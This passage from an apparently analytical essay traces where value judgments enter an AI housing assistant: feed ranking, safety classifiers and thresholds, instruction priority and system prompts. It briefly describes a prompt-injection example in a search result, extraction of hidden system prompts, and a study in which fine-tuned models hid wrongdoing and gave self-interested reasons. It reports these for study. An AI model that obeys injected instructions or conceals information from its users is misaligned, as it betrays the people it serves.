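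X's design does make such choices easier to find. Its model makes about sixty separate predictions, and a later step combines them using weights that anyone can now read. If the model had produced a single relevance score, the same trade-offs would be hidden in its training. However, X has explained the weights less fully than it has disclosed them. The rarity of an action can explain why its weight is large, but not why a feed should favour conversation over usefulness. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's vice-president of product told TechCrunch that engineers will consider changes proposed by outsiders, but X still decides whether to adopt them.

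Outsiders also need to know that X runs the code it has published. In July 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Mick found in December that the public code still lacked a switch that determines whether posts that fish for replies lose the points they get for replies. Even with the complete code, outsiders could not tell why a given person saw a given post. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that explaining that requires the trained models and users' data, which a platform generally cannot release without violating people's privacy.

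Other large platforms publish less than X. When researchers criticised an earlier release of X's recommendation code in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X was the only major social network to have made any such code public. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) present a feed called MySky, on the smaller network Bluesky, that lets users see how it works and change it.

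### Does engagement show what people want?

Platforms that rank by engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares, can offer a serious defence. People's behaviour reveals their preferences, perhaps more accurately than a survey does, since someone may ask for sober policy analysis and then scroll past it. Platforms also have plenty of data on behaviour but rarely learn what users would say they want. A company that replaced its users' choices with its own idea of good content would arguably be making a bigger value judgment. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed.

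Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this defence in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

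Overall, people said they slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings usually vary). For political tweets the preference reversed, to −0.18. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. So the defence barely holds for the feed as a whole and fails for political tweets.

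Ranking by what people say they want has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The ratings allowed only "yes", "indifferent" and "no", so many tweets tied, and the researchers first broke ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, hostility fell sharply without the extra exposure to the reader's own side. The tie-breaking rule, which can look like a programming detail, therefore changed the political content people saw.

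This exploratory exercise used a small pool of tweets, and engagement-based ranking had already picked about half of them. A platform could choose from many more, including civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

More recent evidence about engagement supports this. Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared each user's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). People reply to things that anger them, and a ranker that predicts replies does not distinguish angry replies from grateful ones. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes asking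 users how they prioritise a standard set of values and ranking posts accordingly, though Epstein warns that such feeds could end up echoing personal tastes.

The defence is even weaker for the housing assistant. Suppose the search company trained its ranker on which passages people clicked. The tenant could not click on a passage she never saw, so we cannot tell from her clicks whether she wanted to read about court orders. The sixth passage gets no clicks because of its rank, and a ranker trained on clicks may then keep it there.

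### Moving hostile posts up or down

Even if engagement-based ranking selects hostile posts, it might not change how anyone feels for long. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* by reordering people's feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. The 1,256 participants who finished the study installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and a post with at least four counted as hostile.

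After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for one group and added them higher up for another for a week. Each group had a control group whose feed order did not change. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Seeing more lowered it by 2.48 degrees, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American polarisation. Both intervals nearly reach zero, and a week-long study cannot show whether the effects last. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

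Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement and suggest that any effect would be small, but their figures leave that less certain. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. Those gaps could be due to chance. If they are real, a platform's managers would care a great deal about them and would have to decide how much engagement to give up for a two-degree increase in warmth.

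The experiment also contained value judgments. Someone who thinks that cooperating with the other party is wrong might object to a list that treats this view as a threat to democracy. A cutoff of three or five features would also have moved different posts. The researchers found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans, but that does not settle whether the list is fair.

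Outsiders could run this test, which matters for accountability. Because ranking is a separate layer, the researchers didn't need X's help to reorder the posts it delivered. But they had no access to the posts X had left out, so they had to borrow extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Auditors of the housing assistant would face the same limit if they received only the five passages the model read. The two rows below therefore note who can see the rejected passages and the ranker's weights.

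| Choice | Rejected options | Who decided | Who can change it | Who can see it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top five passages | Keep ten; reserve one of the five places for the housing code | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator, if it saves all forty passages | Put 200 eviction questions to each version; lawyers count answers that omit court orders |
| Rank passages by predicted clicks, with no weight on usefulness | Add lawyers' or tenants' ratings of usefulness, with a stated weight | Search company | Search company | Search company, unless it publishes the weights | Rank the same forty passages with several sets of weights; record where the passage on court orders lands |

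## Finding the value judgments in classifiers and filters

A filter can end the exchange before the retriever runs. Whether it does depends on three choices: the classifier's categories, the labelled examples used to train it, and the threshold, which is the score at which the system acts. For the housing assistant, the safety company chose the categories and labels, and the integrator set the threshold at 0.5. The tenant's message scored 0.4, but if it had scored 0.6, she would have received a refusal.

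### The categories

The category "help with an unlawful act" covers both a burglar trying to get into a house and a tenant trying to stay in her home. The safety company could have put them in separate categories. It could also have added a category for landlords who ask how to change the locks while a tenant is out, which is unlawful in this city without a court order. Such a question would probably get a low score because it reads like ordinary property management. Any of these lists of categories would work, but the choice between them affects who is protected.

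A stricter threshold cannot make a classifier catch a problem it has no category for. The classifier did not block the draft answer because "leaves out a legal right" was not one of its categories.

Commercial and open classifiers differ in the same way. The default list in *SingGuard* (2026) includes politically sensitive content and animal abuse. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three safety classifiers, each with its own categories, and found that they agreed only moderately. Successive versions of one product can differ even more. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran the same requests for misinformation through three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, which flagged 4.2%, 6.1% and 42.6% of the English requests. An integrator that upgraded from the second generation to the third would have blocked about seven times as many without changing its own settings.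 Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether a safety filter should cover misinformation.

Some classifiers leave part of the decision to the integrator. Qwen3Guard, for example, can label a message "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Controversial". In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested its smallest version on harmless messages that resemble hate speech, such as a hateful remark quoted in order to condemn it. When only "Unsafe" counted as a flag, the model flagged 40% to 50% of these messages in ten of the eleven languages tested. When "Controversial" counted too, it flagged 78% to 85%. The test is harder than normal use, and Qwen3Guard was designed to judge requests to a chatbot, but an integrator still has to decide what to do with messages labelled "Controversial".

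### The labels

The best-known evidence that labels reflect the labellers' outlook comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), so someone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it served Black users better.

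Sap and colleagues also varied what they told labellers and what they asked them. When asked whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the dialect and suggested that it hinted at the author's race. Without that information, workers said the tweets offended them personally 26.9% of the time. Whoever writes the labelling instructions therefore makes a value judgment too. About three-quarters of the workers were white, so a different group might have started from different rates.

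Later studies still find differences between dialects, though not always in the same direction. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American text. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image requests in five English dialects. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but it flagged fewer in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation tool instead missed more toxic requests in some dialects. It caught 30.0% of them in standard English, but 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American English and 4.6 fewer in Jamaican English.

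Translating the requests back suggested that they had kept their meaning, although a model may write a dialect more heavily than people do. The penalty disappeared when the researchers retrained the open-source filter's architecture on equal shares of each dialect. In the housing assistant, only the safety company could do this retraining. If the integrator raised the threshold to stop wrongful blocks, it would also let more harmful messages through.

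Hiring labellers from the affected group does not produce a single correct answer. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three groups scored between 0.06 and 0.21. Only 21 people took part, and most were probably familiar with AI research because they were invited through professional networks in the field. Expertise may not help either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether a chatbot's answers were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different clinical frameworks and norms.

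Agreement can be much higher on other material. Two annotators for *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) chose the same action (allow, warn, review or refuse) in 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Someone still had to settle the remaining 4,032.

How to settle disagreements between raters depends on why they disagreed. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people, and inferred the rules each rater seemed to follow. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the policy did not make clear whether that was acceptable. Raters also differed in their values. In one case, college-educated raters judged it unsafe for a chatbot to suggest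 tea for a cough, while those with less education judged it safe.

Better training would reduce the misunderstandings and a clearer policy would reduce the ambiguity, but a difference in values needs a decision that someone can defend. A majority vote treats all three alike, as does the safety company's rule of counting split votes as "unlawful". If its labellers split over the tenant's question because they disagreed about when a tenant may resist a landlord, the company took a side without having to say so.

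Other models increasingly do the labelling. For *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), three existing safety classifiers labelled requests and answers, and they often disagreed. The dataset keeps some of that disagreement by placing contested items at three levels between safe and unsafe. A developer that reduced those levels to a single verdict would adopt another company's categories and hide the evidence that they were contested.

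### The threshold

Suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the messages that score 0.3 really are harmful. The rule for blocking the tenant's message then applies to all of them. With C_block as the cost of a wrongful block and C_miss as the cost of a miss (a harmful message that gets through), it is to block whenever

*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule for any choice between two classes, and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The rule also shows what judgment an existing threshold implies. A threshold of *t* treats one miss as being as bad as (1 − *t*)/*t* wrongful blocks, so an integrator that picks a threshold without considering the harm of each error has still set their relative weight.

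Most integrators will find it easier to count errors than to estimate directly how bad each kind of error is. Suppose residents send the housing assistant 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the safety company offers two settings.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 99 | 119 |
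| No filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Moving from A to B adds 15 misses and avoids 396 wrongful blocks. Since 396/15 is 26.4, an integrator that prefers B to A treats one miss as no worse than about 26 wrongful blocks. B stops 80 harmful requests and causes 99 wrongful blocks, so an integrator that prefers B to no filter treats a miss as at least 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful block.

The safety company could truthfully advertise B as 98.8% accurate, compared with 95% for A. But with no filter, the system would be 99% accurate. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so anyone who thinks they are equally bad should switch the filter off.

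In the housing example, the integrator chose the rate of 26 to 1 if it picked setting B, even if B was the default and nobody there calculated the rate. The safety company limited the options by offering only two settings. Both kinds of error harm the city's residents, but the city had no part in the choice unless its contract gave it one. The council should therefore question the integrator first, and could ask how many tenants it was prepared to turn away to stop one more harmful request.

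A single rate may also be too crude. In Elkan's card example, the cost of a mistake depends on the size of the payment. Similarly, a wrongful block does far more harm to a tenant who has to leave by Friday than to someone with a question about a deposit. The integrator could set a higher threshold for eviction questions. Alternatively, it could send cases with middling scores to a member of staff, which would make both errors less likely but take staff time.

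All of this assumes that the integrator knows what its scores mean. Suppose B is its threshold of 0.5. All 179 blocked messages scored above 0.5, so more than half should be harmful, but only 80 are. The scores are too high, possibly because harmful messages were more common in the training data than in the city. If they made up one in ten of the safety company's examples and one in a hundred of the city's requests, Elkan's correction divides the odds behind every score by 11. A score of 0.5 then means a 1 in 12 chance that a message is harmful, so the threshold treats one miss as being as bad as eleven wrongful blocks, although it appears to weigh the two errors equally. The tenant's 0.4 means a chance of about 6%.

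This correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful messages differs, but other factors can also distort scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that safety classifiers built on language models tend to be overconfident. An integrator should check a labelled sample of its own traffic before using its threshold to infer the trade-off it is making between wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing messages.

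An audit of a classifier should check each language separately. One toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless messages a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of subtly hateful messages in French but only 25% in Portuguese, where it flagged more of the harmless messages. The same threshold therefore set a different balance of errors for each group of speakers. But small samples can exaggerate such gaps. If ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and each is tested on 100 cases, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points on average through chance alone.

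### Classifiers that read a policy

The safety company owns the policy behind built-in categories because it writes the rules its labellers follow. The classifier never receives those rules and has to infer them from the labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Changing a rule therefore means retraining the classifier. An integrator that dislikes how the classifier treats tenants can move the threshold or find another supplier, but it cannot edit the rule.

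OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy along with each message and reason about whether the message breaks it. The integrator supplies the policy and so is responsible for it. It could specify that a landlord who asks how to remove a tenant without a court order is seeking help with an unlawful act, but that a tenant who asks how to stay in her home is not. The city could insist on approving the text, and the council could debate it in public, which would be hard to do with thousands of labelled messages. This gain in accountability depends on the policy being separate from the model.

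The model may not apply the policy as intended, though. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b model matched the correct labels for every policy in a set 46.3% of the time. The test is strict, since an error on any one policy counts as a failure, and GPT-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model, scored only 43.2%. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

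The model also retains judgments made by people other than the integrator. OpenAI developed this approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding agreement with human experts on how policies apply. If the integrator bans "threatening" messages without defining the word, the model may apply a concept of threats it learned in training. The integrator is accountable for the vague wording, but only OpenAI can explain how the model learned that interpretation.

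The written reasoning that accompanies each verdict would be useful in a decision log, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy.

A written policy also doesn't settle how to weigh wrongful blocks against missed harmful messages. In Mozilla.ai's software for running the model, described on its page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, each reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", so the integrator has no score to adjust. The integrator could add "if in doubt, allow" to the policy, but would have to count errors to learn the resulting error rate. Even when a reasoning classifier supplies scores, they may be of little use. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a different reasoning classifier and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When wrongful blocks were limited to 1% of harmless messages, the classifier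 kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. A classifier that gave a label without reasoning had well-calibrated scores. An integrator may therefore lose control of the threshold when it gains the ability to define the categories.

Not every integrator writes its own policy. SingGuard accepts new rules at run time but comes with a default set, and an integrator that keeps the default adopts its supplier's categories. Built-in categories can also return when a pipeline needs to save time and compute. Reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as self-harm to select what its internal reasoning model will review. If a housing assistant worked this way, the policy the council approved would apply only to messages that an older kind of classifier had selected.

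| Choice | Rejected options | Who decided | Who can change it | Who can see it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a tenant's plan to stay and a burglar's plan to break in under one category, "help with an unlawful act" | Separate categories; a written policy that also covers unlawful eviction | Safety company | Safety company; the integrator can only replace the classifier | Integrator sees the category names; only the safety company sees the labelling rules | Run 200 questions from tenants who want to stay and 200 from landlords who want to evict without a court order; compare the shares blocked |
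| Use a threshold of 0.5 for every language and every kind of question | A higher threshold for eviction questions; a threshold for each language; staff review of middling scores | Integrator | Integrator, or the city through its contract | Integrator | Count misses and wrongful blocks at several thresholds, by language and dialect; state how many wrongful blocks one miss is worth |

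## Finding the value judgments in system prompts and the order of instructions

When the filter lets a message through, the system prompt shapes how the model answers it. In the housing assistant, the integrator used it to tell the model to stay neutral, give no legal advice, and suggest mediation before court. These choices are easier to examine than those made in training because they are written in ordinary language. Anyone who has the prompt can go through it line by line and ask what the integrator could have written instead. For example, "Stay neutral" could mean showing both sides equal sympathy or, as the tenant needed, stating the law whichever side it favours.

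Some value judgments in system prompts look like description. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) analysed 1,309 system prompts and found that, in those written for a single purpose, more than 40% of the passages concerned the AI's role or identity. An integrator that introduces its assistant as "a friendly mediator" may think it is only setting a tone, but the role also implies the aim of reaching a settlement, which a tenants' adviser may not share.

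When a system prompt does not cover a situation, the model follows its provider's defaults. Finding the value judgments in this layer therefore requires reading the provider's rules as well as the integrator's text.

### Whose instructions come first

The model receives its instructions as one text, although different parties write them. The model provider may add some, the integrator supplies the system prompt, and the user writes a message. Providers train their models to prioritize some of these sources when instructions conflict.

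OpenAI sets out its order of instructions in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. OpenAI's firm rules come first, then instructions from the developer (OpenAI's word for the integrator), then the user's, then OpenAI's weaker defaults. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb because a firm rule forbids it. If a user asks to be insulted for fun, the model should generally do it, because the rule against abuse is only a default.

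Text the model retrieves ranks lowest. Neumann, Pi and Singh reprint an example in which a web search about a basketball game returns two results, one with the score and one with an instruction to email the user's conversation to an attacker. The model should report the score and ignore the instruction. Likewise, the housing assistant can use a landlords' guide in its index to inform an answer, but it should not follow any instructions in the guide.

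Suppose the tenant had replied, "Forget mediation. Does he need a court order?" Her request conflicts with the instruction to avoid anything that reads like legal advice, and the integrator outranks her. A model that applied the order of instructions strictly might send her back to the mediation service. But under the current Spec, models should also follow the spirit of an instruction and consider consequences that its author may have overlooked, and the city presumably doesn't want to help landlords evade the law. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a limit on this from the Spec, a warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The rules alone don't determine what the model would tell her, so the integrator has to test it.

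The order of instructions is a value judgment. A provider could let users overrule integrators on questions about the users' legal rights and still have a usable product. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. That is a reason not to leave the choice to the model, but it doesn't explain why an integrator should outrank a user. A better reason for that ranking is that many products need limits their users can't remove. A homework tutor that gave students the answers on request would be useless to the school that bought it. This argument is much weaker when the limit keeps a tenant from learning that she can stay in her home.

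### What an integrator can change

OpenAI last revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

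An integrator can change the model's tone, level of detail, format and even point of view, but can't remove the firm rules, which mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Truthfulness and objectivity fall in between, as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI argues that this requirement keeps any change transparent. That is true when the user gives the instruction, but if the integrator gives it in a hidden system prompt, the change is transparent only to people who can read the prompt.

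The Spec guarantees the tenant little. OpenAI promises never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) encouraged developers who build on its models to follow the same principles but did not require them to. Mowshowitz reports that this group of principles has not changed since. Because the tenant used the city's website, nobody had made her such a promise.

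The version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026 treats the integrator (in its terms, the "operator") rather like an employer whom Claude trusts within limits. Claude should follow the operator's reasonable instructions even when no reason is given. The operator can adjust or restrict Claude's default behavior, but it cannot change a short list of absolute prohibitions, and it may not turn Claude against its users. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

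Under the first of those guarantees, the model in the housing case could still have withheld legal advice, but it would have had to tell the tenant that it was doing so. She would then have known that her question had a legal side that the model had not addressed.

Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Rules are easier for a forum to use, because an auditor can compare an answer with a rule. A model with good judgment might do better in a case that no rule anticipated, but it is harder to establish afterwards whether the model judged badly. OpenAI doesn't claim that rules are enough, and expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broader dispositions, such as communicating uncertainty well.

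Both documents describe intentions. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models and acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave. The provider can also change the rules while an integrator's prompt stays the same. In October, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. This change may make little practical difference, but an integrator whose assistant files court forms would want to check its effect and should record which version of the provider's rules it relied on.

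### The same fact in two places

Integrators also use system prompts to give the model facts about the user. The city might add a tenant's disability from its records to the prompt, or the tenant might mention it in her message. Ideally, the model's answer would not depend on which of them supplied the fact.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if a description of the user appears in the system prompt or in the user's own message. The study used 50 descriptions, such as "Christian", "socialist" and "union leader", and six commercial models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three companies. Either the system prompt or the user's message identified the user as, say, a Christian. For each kind of user, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a sentiment classifier scored how negative the texts were.

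For each group *j* that a model described, the researchers calculated

*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ,

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the negativity of the description written for audience *i*. If a model describes centrists with a score of 0.7 to socialists and 0.1 to its most favourable audience, *B* for centrists is 0.6. Averaging over all 50 groups gives the model's bias in that condition. The table shows how much higher this average was when the information stood in the system prompt.

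| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Neumann and colleagues write that the system prompt produced more bias in every model, but GPT-4o mini shows no increase. The difference is clear in the other five, and it is always bigger in the larger model. For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who prop up economic inequality. For a nationalist, it described them as lacking courage. When users identified themselves in their own messages, both got much the same bland account of centrists as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

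These figures measure how much descriptions vary with the audience, so they do not show that system prompts make descriptions more negative overall. One extreme audience out of 50 can also produce a large range.

The two conditions also differed in wording, which is a more serious problem. The user's message was only "I am a Christian", while the system prompt added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that gave a socialist a socialist's view of centrists was arguably following that instruction. To isolate the effect of position, someone would have to put the same sentence in both places. The experiment does show that a line an integrator might write to make answers more relevant can make them partisan.

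A second experiment asked the models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including loans, disaster relief and organ transplants. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Four cases form six pairs, so without ties

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6.

In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. Five of the six pairs kept their order and one switched, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. That switch could decide whether the patient in case B or the patient in case C gets the organ. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, the model also answered in an unrequested imitation of African American English.

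When the prompts named the user's group outright, putting that information in the system prompt moved rankings further from the ones produced with no information about the user than putting it in the user's message did, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompts only hinted at the group through tastes and habits, the user's message had more effect in the larger models. These results don't support a general rule about which position is safer.

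All six models date from 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to the models integrators use now. The method is still useful, and the researchers have published their code, so the housing assistant's integrator could run it on its current model with eviction questions, keeping the wording the same in both positions.

### When the prompt and the training pull in different directions

The system prompt acts on a model that already has leanings from training. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) varied both to see how they combine. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three small open models (Llama 3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Pixtral). They trained one version on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a public dataset based on Reddit discussions, and the other on norm-breaking counterparts written by GPT-5 mini.

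The original model and both fine-tuned versions then faced 100 dilemmas under three conditions: no prompt about values, a prompt urging them to follow norms of honesty and fairness, and a prompt urging the opposite. In half the dilemmas, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding something from a partner. In the rest, a system for managing staff discovers that favouritism put an unqualified person ahead of a qualified one. The model had to decide whether to reveal what it knew and explain its choice. Two researchers, who did not know which condition an answer came from, classified 180 explanations for each model, or about 20 per combination.

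With no prompt about values, 40% of the original Llama model's explanations cited safety rules, 40% cited moral principles, and 20% appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. In the version fine-tuned to break norms, 85% appealed to self-interest. The prompt for honesty and fairness reduced that share to zero in every version. The opposing prompt raised it to 85% in the original model, the same level as fine-tuning had produced. Training on good norms offered little protection against the opposing prompt, under which only 15% of that version's explanations cited safety.

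The effect of each layer therefore depends on the other. Fine-tuning on norm-breaking material raised the rate of self-interested explanations by 65 percentage points when the prompt was silent about values, but had no effect when the prompt urged honesty. If an integrator built on the fine-tuned model with the honesty prompt, and an engineer later deleted that prompt to save money, the rate would jump from zero to 85%, and the deletion would look like the whole cause. With the original model, the same deletion would have raised the rate only to 20%. The engineer's share of the harm would depend on which model was used, so a forum assessing it should question the model's supplier as well.

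The exact percentages are less certain than this pattern because each is based on about 20 explanations, so 85% means roughly 17. The other models followed the pattern less closely. About 70% of the norm-breaking Qwen's explanations still cited moral principles when the prompt didn't mention values, and Pixtral was often incoherent. The figures also measure the reasons models gave, not what they did. Nguyen and colleagues are also inconsistent about which action is safe. They first present concealment as the safe choice because it protects privacy, but later treat it as the failure and disclosure as the honest answer. Someone who values confidentiality highly could interpret several of their results the opposite way.

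They propose treating a model's explanations as testimony that a forum can question, but their results give good grounds for caution. Llama gave self-interested reasons equally often whether the cause was its fine-tuning or its prompt, so an investigator who read only the explanations could not have told which party to question. In one case, the norm-breaking model hid the executives' intervention and cited confidentiality and the company's reputation. It did not cite its training data, which the researchers knew was the difference because they had changed it.

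Coherence does not make a model's explanation better evidence of what caused its answer. On a separate test of everyday situations, 63.4% of the norm-breaking Llama's answers were wrong by the reference norms but internally consistent. The researchers concede that explanations may not capture what happens inside a model. An explanation can still be worth keeping, because it records what the user was told and may suggest something to test. If the housing assistant's explanation for recommending mediation is that mediation is quicker, the integrator should remove the mediation instruction and see whether the advice changes.

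### Who gets to read the prompt

The tenant might have treated the mediation advice differently if she had known that the integrator told the model to put it first. Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people and found that 43.1% knew system prompts exist, 45% had suspected something similar, and only 11.9% had been fully unaware of them. The participants were keen users of AI, and 44% used it at least daily, so the tenants of an average city probably know less.

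Most participants (89%) wanted at least some transparency, with 27% preferring to see the full prompt and 23% a summary. Many wanted disclosure when they first used a system (60%) and whenever it was updated (55%). Most also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely.

When the researchers gathered their collection in July 2025, Anthropic and xAI had officially released their chatbots' system prompts, but most developers kept theirs confidential. Microsoft suggested wording for its customers in which the model declines to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

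Companies have real reasons to keep system prompts secret. A published prompt can help attackers write messages that override it, show people how to get around safety rules, and give competitors work that took months. Most participants still wanted transparency, although 73% considered the security concern valid and 57% considered the misuse concern valid.

However, secrecy hides prompts from people with a legitimate reason to read them more than from attackers. Enthusiasts trick models into revealing their prompts and post the results online. By July 2025, one collection had about 65,900 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A determined attacker can often find a copy, but the tenant would not think to look. The council could not rely on a leaked copy either, since it may be incomplete or out of date.

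The case for secrecy also varies between instructions. A rule for recognising disguised attacks becomes somewhat less effective once attackers can read it. Publishing the instruction to suggest mediation first wouldn't help attackers, and the main risk is that tenants will object. An integrator could publish the instructions that affect how it treats people and show the security rules to the city's auditors in confidence. That would address most of the security concern, though a competitor could still copy the published instructions. That risk seems acceptable for a service that a city pays for and tenants depend on.

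Disclosure is more useful for system prompts than for most layers because a person can read a prompt in minutes and change it almost as quickly. Nobody can read a model's values from its weights, and changing those values takes more training. After the tenant's case, the integrator could rewrite the mediation instruction and rerun its 200 eviction questions the same afternoon. xAI and OpenAI have similarly edited prompts to correct Grok and GPT-4o.

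The same speed lets values change without outsiders noticing. Within months, Anthropic changed its prompts for Claude from permitting some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content. Outsiders could follow the change because Anthropic published the prompts. The city can follow changes to the housing assistant's prompts only if the integrator keeps every version, with its date and the name of whoever approved it.

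| Choice | Rejected options | Who decided | Who can change it | Who can see it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
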